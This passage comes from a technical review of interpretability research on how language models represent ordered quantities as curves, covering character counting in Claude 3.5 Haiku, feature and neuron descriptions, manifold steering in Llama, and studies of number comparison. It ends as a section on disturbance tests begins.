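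Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as the best compromise between these extremes, so its shape solves a packing problem. Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. If the counts formed a loop, the table of similarities would be circulant, like the one for the days of the week, and its eigenvectors would be waves. Packing the vectors into a few dimensions means keeping only the waves with the largest eigenvalues, which are those with the lowest frequencies.

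For example, suppose that only very close neighbours should be similar, so that the slow waves are all about the same size. Five dimensions have room for the constant wave and the waves with one and two cycles. Two counts separated by an angle θ on the loop then have a similarity of about

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity is 1 at θ = 0, falls through zero at 72 degrees to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then climbs back to 0.2 on the far side of the loop. Haiku's average activations have the same *ringing* pattern, in which similarity is positive for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for those farther away. The same waves appear as ripples in the shape of the curve.

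In a simulation, the researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop, although the simulation didn't assume any waves. The loop bent more sharply when each point attracted fewer neighbours or the space had more dimensions. In three dimensions, it looked like the seam of a baseball.

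The packing account describes a good solution if training favours counts that are easy to tell apart in few dimensions, but it does not prove that training favours them. The symmetry in word statistics that explains the loop of months does not apply directly, because the character count is not a word in the text and the model has to compute it.

### How attention heads use the curve

The computation starts with the length of each token, which the input embeddings already encode. The average embeddings for each token length, from 1 to 14 characters, lie roughly on a circle that also oscillates in a third direction.

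Five heads in the model's first layer do most of the early counting. At the start of a line, each head attends to the previous newline, and as the line grows, its attention shifts to the most recent tokens. The heads shift at different points. One attends to the newline for roughly the first four tokens and meanwhile adds a vector that points towards counts of 5 to 20. Once its attention has left the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, or 40 characters at about five characters per token, so the head adds a vector for counts near 40. It also corrects for token length, lowering its estimate if the recent tokens are short and raising it if they are long.

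Each of these heads moves the activation almost along a straight ray, so no single head could produce the curve. Their outputs add up to a curve because the heads switch at different points. Heads in the next layer take this rough count as an extra input and refine it. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the two layers reach 0.97. The researchers left the MLP blocks out of this part of the analysis because attention had four times as much effect on the count.

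The model also needs the line width. At each newline token, it computes the length of the line that just ended and represents it on a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines.

Other heads, which they call *boundary heads*, compare the two curves. A circle is enough to explain how. Suppose the query for a token at count i is a point at angle ω(i + s), and the key for a line of width k is a point at angle ωk. Their dot product is

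cos(ω(k − i − s))

which is largest when k − i = s, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when s characters remain, whatever the width. (On a full circle the peak would repeat after every turn, but the extra ripples make the other peaks weaker.) If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the product would be a multiple of i × k. That keeps rising as the line grows and has no peak at the boundary.

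The weights of the boundary heads fit this explanation. In the residual stream, the direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices act on these directions, the highest similarity is close to 1, and it occurs where the count is slightly less than the width. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer leave almost no pattern.

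A single boundary head can't distinguish every distance from the edge. One of them, for example, gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs is a curve on which each distance has its own place. Two directions account for 92% of the curve's variation. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that others must exist to supply the curvature, and then found them. This is one of the few cases in the literature where a geometric description led to a correct prediction about parts of a model that nobody had yet examined.

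Near the end of the forward pass, the model combines the number of characters remaining, r, with the length of the likely next token, l. If these lie along perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, the activation contains

x = r a + l b

and (a − b)·x = r − l. The word fits if this number is zero or more, so a flat boundary separates the two decisions. If both quantities lay along a, their sum would be all that the activation contained. Having 3 characters left before a 5-character word would look the same as having 5 left before a 3-character word.

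In Haiku, the two sets of vectors are nearly perpendicular and only moderately curved. A flat boundary based on the averages had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning that it correctly ranked 91% of pairs in which one token came just before a line break and the other didn't. The researchers used only features, not geometry, to explain how the model chooses the word "aluminum".

### Ablation, patching and "visual illusions"

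To test whether the model uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted it from one early layer and compared this with deleting random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the count subspace raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a newline.

In a more precise test, they changed the count that the model had computed in the "aluminum" example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average at some other count c, they replaced the activation x with

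x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to control whether the model predicted a newline. A similar swap in the subspace for characters remaining also worked.

The third test used ordinary text. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark the start of a changed passage of code. In the original "aluminum" prompt, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt while keeping the line the same length. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "visual illusion", by analogy with drawings that make equal lines look unequal. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions,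 and most lowered the probability moderately but left a line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

The illusions are good evidence that the researchers found the right heads, but they do not test the shape of the curve. The swaps come closer to testing it, because they show that the subspace matters and that points on the curve work as counts. But every vector swapped in was the average for a real count, so it was already on the curve. A model that used 150 separate vectors, in which the points between them represented nothing, would pass the same test.

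The weights of the boundary heads are better evidence for the shape. A linear map within a six-dimensional subspace is a 6-by-6 matrix with 36 entries, but it must set 900 coordinates to move each of 150 points to the position of the point a few counts ahead. No such matrix would exist for randomly scattered points. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, most sharply bent curves don't allow this shift either, but a curve built from waves does, because each wave lies in a plane that the matrix can rotate. The comparison therefore depends on the regular arrangement of the counts, and that dependence is a large part of the claim that the model uses the curve's shape. The model may not need every ripple, which could be tested by patching the curve's components one at a time.

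*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found weaker evidence for a counting helix in a different model. Deleting three directions at layer 5, a plane for the turns of the helix and an axis for the count, had little effect on line breaking at ordinary widths and did more damage as the lines got longer. This is a smaller intervention than deleting Haiku's whole six-dimensional subspace, so the remaining dimensions or other layers may have made up for the loss. An ideal helix fitted to the activations of individual tokens, over counts from 20 to 300, accounted for only 18% of the variance in the base model and no more than 34% in two fine-tuned versions.

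### Can two descriptions both be literal?

One can also describe the same computation in Haiku using features instead of a curve. In this account, ten features represent the count, other features represent the width, and each boundary head has a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call the two accounts dual, meaning that they describe the same object.

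The researchers prefer the curve where it is available, because describing the model in terms of features breaks it into many small pieces, a burden they call a *complexity tax*. With the curve, they can describe a boundary head as a rotation and an offset instead of a table of interactions. However, the features made it possible to find the curve. The team had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they had not expected the width to be present only at newline tokens. A researcher also needs to know which variable a curve represents before plotting it, which is easy for a character count and hard for something like tone.

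Two equivalent descriptions can both be literally true. For example, the position of a clock's hand can be described by its angle or by the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its tip, and no measurement could show that only one of these is right. If features and curves are equivalent in this way, it can still be literally true that the curve exists and that the computation depends on it, but not that the model uses the curve *instead of* features. The curve's simplicity is a good reason to choose it as an explanation, but it isn't evidence against the description in terms of features.

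The equivalence is only approximate. The features reproduce the curve with kinks, and they also capture a difference that the curve hides by averaging over all line widths. Of three features active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responds at every width, another mostly in wide text and a third mostly near the edge. Still, three crosscoders of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so the ten features are not just an accident of one training run.

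Other curves may not divide so neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that features can in principle capture a curve by each covering part of it. In practice, sparse autoencoders often cut some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and cover others several times over, which leaves a collection of local detectors with no obvious order. The complexity tax is then higher, and someone who had only the features might not realise there was a curve.

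### Single neurons as the unit of description

In late 2026, several researchers argued for a third unit of description, the neuron. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by another matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons would change the model's output, unlike rotating the residual stream. Neurons are therefore part of the model's design, whereas researchers construct features and curves by fitting them to activations. If "literal" means naming the model's own parts, neurons are the most literal of the three units.

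In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the usual objection, that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things, is mostly untrue of modern models. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

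*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap's work for Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. Facts were still spread over many neurons, although those neurons usually represented related concepts.

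A description in terms of neurons can also be short. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other neurons stayed at their average values. General text requires more neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selectable parts of a model's MLP layers, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per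 token as the smallest.

The line-breaking study suggests that a model could use both neurons and "directions and manifolds in activation space", which Tigges and colleagues present as alternatives. Haiku counts mainly with attention heads, which contain no MLP neurons. A boundary head compares the count with the line width by taking a dot product of two vectors, and a list of neurons does not describe that operation. Neurons could still respond to the curve, because a neuron's input weights pick out one direction and the rippled curve goes back and forth along most directions. A neuron could therefore respond to a limited range of counts, much as the ten features do. This makes neurons a more direct alternative to features, for describing MLP blocks, than to curves, for describing attention.

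### Other models and other quantities

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, using 1,000 documents with a line width of 150 characters. For several models, the table gives the share of line breaks predicted correctly, the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count, the probe's R² at that layer, and how much of the variance among average activations three directions explained.

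| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (range over four sizes for line breaks) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models that broke lines well had smooth curves ordered by character count, while GPT-2, which broke lines badly, had a much less regular curve. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the difference. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more. The best layer in these models was never one of the first two, whereas Haiku's count was already clear after layer 1.

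Of the two Pythia models, the smaller one got far fewer line breaks right, even though the probe read the count slightly better in it and its average activations were almost as compact. A model can therefore have a good curve and still fail at the task the curve is supposed to help with. T-Tech replicated the curve but not the computation, because it did not trace the boundary heads or alter any activations.

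In three of the models, the helix completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Because the data include only one line width, we can't tell whether the length of the turn depends on that width or just on the range of counts that T-Tech averaged over.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in four other tasks: tracking how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, which row and column of a table a token is in, and a number's size, rounded down to a power of ten. They used two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, and again averaged the activations for each value.

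For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the averages at middle and later layers. Indentation needed two or three directions to reach that level, except in some layers of Qwen3-4B, and table rows needed one to four. The size of a number needed four or five, and its averages did not fall in order, though a probe could partly read the size. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a clean curve appears when the token itself almost determines the value, and that values the model has to gather from several positions or from meaning produce messier shapes. This suggestion rests on only four tasks, and the character count has a clean curve in Haiku even though it depends on every token since the last newline.

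Their positive cases are also weaker than they appear. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, which is what the linear representation hypothesis would predict for a simple quantity. The averages for bracket depth may not even form a line. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction while depths 2 to 10 had nearly the same direction, and one distant point and one tight cluster would also put almost all the variance in a single direction. The probes for bracket depth were also right on at least 99% of their training examples but on only 53% to 57% of new ones.

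Some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the averages for indentation strongly while keeping them in order, much as the boundary heads do in Haiku. Its heads rearranged the averages for number size almost as strongly but scrambled their order. To test whether the subspaces mattered, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three leading directions of an activation with those from a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing three random directions had almost no effect. But they had chosen the three leading directions for how well these separated the values, so replacing them was bound to reduce the accuracy of a probe for those values. They did not measure whether the model's own predictions changed.

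## Interventions: does the model use the whole curve?

The character-count swaps in Haiku used only averages for real counts, so they did not show whether the model uses the parts of the curve between those averages. A steering experiment tests those parts by moving an activation in small steps from one value to another, running the remaining layers after each step, and recording the model's predictions.

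### Two ways from Monday to Thursday

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the last token's activation at layer 28 over all prompts with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve exactly through the averages. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.

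They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. To measure how far apart two lists p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = (1/√2) |√p − √q|

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities in p. The average outputs for the days also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on that day's neighbours.

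Next, they took pairs of answers and connected each pair's average activations in two ways. *Linear steering* follows the straight line between them, and *manifold steering* follows the fitted curve. At each of 50 points along each path, they wrote the activation into the model for 16 prompts and averaged the outputs.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changes from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On a straight path, probability jumps between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together get more probability than any single correct type of answer.

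A path's score is the sum of the distances from each of its 50 outputs to the nearest point on the output curve. For this step, the distance is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. The paper calls the sum an energy, but it resembles a density energy rather than a dynamic one, so a low score is not evidence for a landscape.

The table gives their main results. The first two columns of numbers show how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two come from a reverse test, which starts from the outputs.

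| Answers | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Reverse test R², path found | Reverse test R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

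The curved path had the lower energy in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. In the days task, both energies are small. The straight path's total of 0.93 over 50 points averages about 0.02 per point, or an overlap Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) of about 98% with a natural output. Most of the straight path therefore seems to give ordinary outputs for one day or another, with the unnatural outputs concentrated around the jump.

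The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving an activation along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row and hardly affected the column. The nouns were not arranged this way in the training text, so the sheet cannot come directly from word statistics like those that explain the loop of weekdays.

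The larger Llama 3.1 70B was less certain on weekday questions that required adding more days. When the questions were grouped by the number of days added, the groups formed a series of circles stacked into a curved tube. Steering around a circle moved the model's answer through the weekdays in order, while the model stayed about as uncertain as it normally was on that group's questions.

### What the fitted curve guarantees

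Some of these results would appear even if the days did not form a circle. Suppose each day's activation were a vector of length 1 in its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, so that every pair of days was the same distance apart. Suppose also that the score for each day were 10 times the activation's coordinate in that day's direction. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, those two days would each score 5 and the others 0. The probabilities would be about 49% for Monday, 49% for Thursday and 0.3% for Tuesday, which is teleportation. A curve through the seven points in the order of the week would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday only because the researcher drew it that way.

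The high correlations have the same weakness. In this example, each day adds a fixed distance along the activation curve and a fixed distance along the output curve, so the two distances would correlate perfectly even without a circle.

The straight-line distances are more informative. They would all be equal in the example, but in Llama their correlation with the output distances is 0.89 for days, which is good evidence that the days are arranged roughly in a circle. For ages, the correlation is only 0.36, so a separate direction for each age, with some similarity between neighbouring ages, may describe the activations about as well as a curve does. Wurgaft and colleagues also supplied the order of the letters and ages when they fitted those curves, whereas they inferred the order of the days and months from the activations.

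Wurgaft and colleagues do not report two controls that would help test whether the model uses the whole curve. The first would join each day's average to the next with a straight segment, so that the path still passed through the averages but did not follow the smooth curve between them. If this path worked equally well, the model would need the averages in the right order, but not the curvature between them. The second, stricter control would fit the curve to every second age and check the model's answers at the ages left out.

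Besides their shape, the two paths differ in how much of the activation they replace. Manifold steering replaced the activation only in the 64 directions in which a task's activations vary most, and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which could erase other information about the prompt. This makes no difference for days and letters, because those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, whose activations can differ in at most 48 and 47 directions, so 64 directions cover every difference. But there are 84 prompts for months and 909 for ages, and in those tasks some of the straight path's extra energy may come from the lost information. Keeping the rest of the activation on both paths would rule out this explanation.

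### The circle and the sum

Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished working out the concept, which makes the experiment less informative about how the model works it out. The two curves also have much less freedom to differ this close to the output, though Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls their match striking. Because the final activations determine the probabilities, any orderly arrangement of the outputs must already be present in those activations in some form. The same is probably true to a large extent four layers earlier.

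Repeating the comparison at earlier layers would help. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that steering between average activations at layer 19 of the same model changed the outputs smoothly for concepts such as days, colours and temperatures. But its weekday example goes from Wednesday to Thursday, which are neighbours on the loop, so the straight and curved paths between them are almost the same.

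Tracing the computation gives a clearer answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than starting at August and moving halfway round the loop. It adds the same way for different kinds of concept, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12.

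So Llama has a loop of months but does not find the answer by moving around it. The loop at layer 28 is better understood as how the model represents the answer after computing it. Features that repeat every 10 numbers can also be pictured as circles, like those in the small network that added numbers modulo 53. Llama may therefore use circular geometry to add, though not the circle that appears when a researcher plots the months.

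### Searching backwards from the outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues picked a path along the output curve, such as Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimisation program to search for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They call the result a *pullback*. The search began on the straight line between the two average activations, so nothing forced it to visit the averages in between. They then measured how closely the path it found followed the activation curve:

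R² = 1 − (squared distances from the path to the curve) / (squared distances from the path to its own centre)

A path that lies on the curve has an R² of 1. The path found by the search reached 0.77 for days, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The path for ages reached only 0.47, compared with 0.24, so it was closer to the curve than the straight line was, but still well away from it.

This is better evidence than teleportation, but the search could change an activation only in the 32 directions, out of 4,096, in which the task's activations vary most. The R² also doesn't measure detours in directions that the curve barely extends in. In the months, letters and ages tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on changes in the activation's length, to keep the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for a penalty suggests that very different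 activations can produce much the same outputs. In the days task they used no penalty, and the path still bent towards the curve.

A search through all 4,096 directions would show whether the curve is the easiest route to these outputs or just the easiest within the chosen directions. Searching in 32 random directions would provide a baseline. Wurgaft and colleagues report only the search within the chosen directions for these tasks.

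They also ran the reverse test on their model of a car on a hill, and the path they found almost coincided with the curve. But in that experiment, an "output" is a list of probabilities for the car's positions, which a formula calculates from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so the formula itself produces much of the match. The images the model predicted are more independent evidence.

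A more general problem is that these scores define success as staying close to the model's behaviour without intervention, but people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answers in their tasks are the concepts themselves, and that behaviours such as refusal or flattery may show any geometry they have less directly. A fairer test would specify the desired output in advance, without using the fitted output curve.

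### Steering a model's estimate

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used such a target. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Sarfati and colleagues describe the model as having a belief about μ and σ. When they kept σ at 100 and varied μ from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve. When they fixed μ and varied σ, the activations formed a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

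They then steered activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, aiming to keep σ at 100. Steering in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 raised the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve raised the mean and kept σ close to 100.

This result is more surprising than it looks, because a straight path would work perfectly for an ideal bell curve. The scores that produce one are

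log p(n) = nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²) + c

where n is the next number and c is the same for every n. With σ fixed, the scores change in a straight line as μ changes. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500, with the same σ. Sarfati and colleagues steered activations from the last layer, where the scores depend linearly on the activation except for a final normalisation. The extra width must therefore come from that normalisation or from the imperfect way the model represents a bell curve. The task itself does not require a curved path.

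It is also unclear whether the wider distributions are unnatural. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but the distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model also produces wide distributions without steering, when it changes its estimate. Straight-line steering might push it into a similar state of uncertainty. Comparing the steered activations with those recorded after the switch could test this.

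Sarfati and colleagues also could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of μ and σ by simply adding a point from one curve to a point from the other. At least in this case, a Minkowski sum of two curved features does not describe the activations well.

### Unnatural activations that still work

Staying on a curve may help only because it keeps the activation within its usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined how far three common interventions push activations outside that range. One adds the difference between two average activations, and another edits the features of a sparse autoencoder. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), uses training to find the directions that control a chosen behaviour.

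The *earth mover's distance* measures the gap between altered and natural activations as the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. By this measure, all three methods produced activations that were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. These kinds of intervention can still produce the intended behaviour with high accuracy.

A model can therefore respond sensibly to activations that it would not produce by itself. This counts against the idea that an intervention must stay on the curve to work. It also makes a successful intervention weaker evidence about normal processing, because an unusual activation may trigger a computation that ordinary text never triggers.

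Manifold steering may have this problem too. Wurgaft and colleagues judged how natural a path was only by its outputs. For months and ages, they made each steered activation by combining a point on the curve with the rest of an activation from a prompt that often had a different answer. Measuring the earth mover's distance for both kinds of path would show how much closer the curved path stays to natural activations.

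The sparse autoencoder study uses the same idea to explain why steering with a single feature often works badly. If each feature covers only a patch of a curve, strengthening one feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. This is plausible, but the study does not test it against other explanations. A footnote describes the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leaves open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

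### Comparing numbers along a straight line

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a task for which one straight direction is enough. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, for the larger of two numbers. At layer 13, the activations for different numbers lie along a curve. Using DAS, the researchers looked for a single direction u, of length 1, that controls the comparison. They then replaced an activation x with

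x′ = x + (u·(x\* − x)) u

where x\* is the activation for a different number. This changes the position along u and nothing else.

In one example, the prompt asked for the maximum of 12 and 61. When the activation for 12 was moved along u to the position that 99 would have, the model answered "12". It treated the first number as the larger one but still gave that number's original value. For two-digit numbers, changes along u had the intended effect in 94% of new cases.

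The researchers also traced what happens next. An attention head copies information about the first number to the position of the second. The activation there then contains

v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers and v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular directions. The functions f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers, so a flat boundary in the plane of v₁ and v₂ can separate the cases where y₁ is larger from those where y₂ is larger. In practice, MLP neurons first compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these partial results. Freezing 12 of the neurons made changes in the plane much less effective.

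Qwen therefore has a curved representation of numbers but can compare them using only their positions along straight lines. However, DAS selects a direction because changing it alters the answer, so it can find one that the model does not normally use. The copying head and the neurons make that less likely here. The changes also show that the directions are sufficient to control the answer, but the model might be able to reach the same answer without them. The finding applies to quantities with a natural order, not to cycles such as the week.

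### Crystal or clay

In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (November 2026), Hindupur, Fel and Ba suggested how curved steering and straight-line comparison could both work. On what they call the *crystal-like* view, a curve is a single object, and interventions must respect its whole shape. They propose a *clay-like* view, on which different parts of the curve have separate functions, and a researcher can change one part without preserving the rest. Fel also worked on the manifold steering study, so the two papers don't come from rival camps.

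The test used an attention model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its input is a sequence of 100 numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, and at every position it must output the largest number so far. For 3, 8, 5, the correct outputs are 3, 8, 8. Each number i has a learned vector Eᵢ with 128 components. The model has one attention layer, with the query, key and value matrices all fixed to the identity, and no MLP block. Each possible answer j has a second learned vector Uⱼ, and its score is Uⱼ·z, where z is the attention layer's output. The trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

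The model has to do two things: select the largest number and then identify it. Suppose the current number is q, the largest so far is m, and k is a smaller number in the sequence. Attention favours m over k if E_q·E_m is greater than E_q·E_k. Now choose a direction p of length 1 and split every vector into a part along p and a remainder perpendicular to it:

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ, with p·rᵢ = 0

In the product of two such vectors, the terms that mix p with a remainder are zero, so

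E_q·E_m = a_q a_m + r_q·r_m

Subtracting the same expression for k gives

E_q·E_m − E_q·E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q·(r_m − r_k)

The first term on the right is the *order term*. If a is positive and increases with the number, this term always favours the larger number. The second term comes from the remainders and can reinforce or oppose the order term. For example, if a_q = 2, a_m = 5 and a_k = 4, the order term is 2, so the remainders can change the winner only if they contribute less than −2.

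Hindupur and colleagues used the direction in which the 1,000 vectors vary most as p. It accounted for 70% of the variance, and position along it rose almost perfectly with the number. The order term outweighed the remainders in about 99% of all combinations of q, m and k, but in only 45% of those where m and k were consecutive numbers.

The order part is not enough to identify a number. If every vector were just aᵢp, the score for answer j would be aᵢ(p·Uⱼ), and the same answer would win for every i. The remainder solves this problem, but it does not have to be curved. Hindupur and colleagues give an example in which all the vectors lie on a straight line that misses the origin, with Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and Uⱼ = (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²). The score is then

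Eᵢ·Uⱼ = 2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

which is highest when j = i. The trained model's remainders nevertheless formed swirling curves. Similar curves appeared when the researchers used a different readout that could, in principle, identify numbers placed along a single ray. The bends therefore do not seem to be there because the task needs them. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that they reflect a symmetry like the one behind the loop of months, though they do not know why this model would have it.

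To test whether the two parts have separate functions, the researchers changed the vector of the second number in a sequence. Suppose that number is 400, the largest so far, and 600 appears later. If they replace only the order part with that of 700, the model should keep answering 400 after 600 appears, because the changed number still ranks above 600. If they replace only the remainder with that of 700, the model should answer 700 at first and switch to 600 when it appears. The table shows how often each change transferred the new number's order and identity.

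| Part replaced | Order carried over | Identity carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Order part | 40% of positions | Under 1% |
| Remainder | Under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The separation is clear, although transferring the order part often failed to transfer the order. One reason is that the new number was only 5 larger than the next largest in the relevant stretch, and attention tends to divide between nearly tied numbers. A second experiment replaced the largest number with a smaller decoy and gave the decoy the original number's order part. The model then answered with the decoy 87% of the time.

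As a control, Hindupur and colleagues made the same replacements along other directions, but this carried over neither order nor identity. These changes were much smaller, averaging 1.1 to 2.2 units compared with 12.5 along p, because the numbers differ mostly along p. The control therefore does not fully separate the effects of direction and size.

A linear probe trained to predict the number from its vector had an R² of 0.981, but its direction was about 78 degrees from p (cosine similarity 0.216), so the probe was a poor guide to the direction that controls the comparison.

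No actual number has a vector with the order part of 700 and the remainder of 400, yet the model often treats such a vector as the clay-like view predicts. This is strong evidence against the crystal-like view for this model, but it does not show that the curve in the remainders is useless. Every swapped-in remainder came from an actual number, so, as in Haiku, the experiment did not test the stretches of the curve between the points.

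Hindupur and colleagues accept that some computations may depend on a curve's whole shape, and cite the character-count curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* as a possible example. On their account, an intervention has to preserve different information for different computations. Comparing two numbers requires only their order, while producing a natural list of probabilities for the days requires all the information that the last few layers use. A point on the fitted curve supplies all of it.

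They claim only that the clay-like division can emerge in a minimal model, not that it is common in large ones. The division also depends on the model's design. When they based attention on the distance between vectors instead of the dot product, the order direction disappeared, and the strongest direction accounted for just 2.7% of the variance. That model still got 96.3% of answers right, by a method they did not analyse.

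In the small model, a number's vector serves as both query and key, so a smaller number's vector must have a higher dot product with a larger number's vector than with itself. This is possible only if larger numbers have longer vectors. Real transformers also use dot products, but their learned query and key matrices remove that requirement. The Qwen experiment is the closest test in a large model, and there too, changing one direction made the model rank 12 above 61 without turning 12 into 99.

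## Disturbance tests: are there basins across layers?

Steering experiments can show whether a model uses a curve, but not whether anything pulls an activation back after a push. The landscape metaphor implies such a pull. Ordinary training does not produce the weights that would guarantee an energy function, so researchers have to test for basins experimentally. They disturb an activation partway through a forward pass, run the remaining layers and measure how much the disturbance changes the result.

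### Flat stretches and sharp jumps

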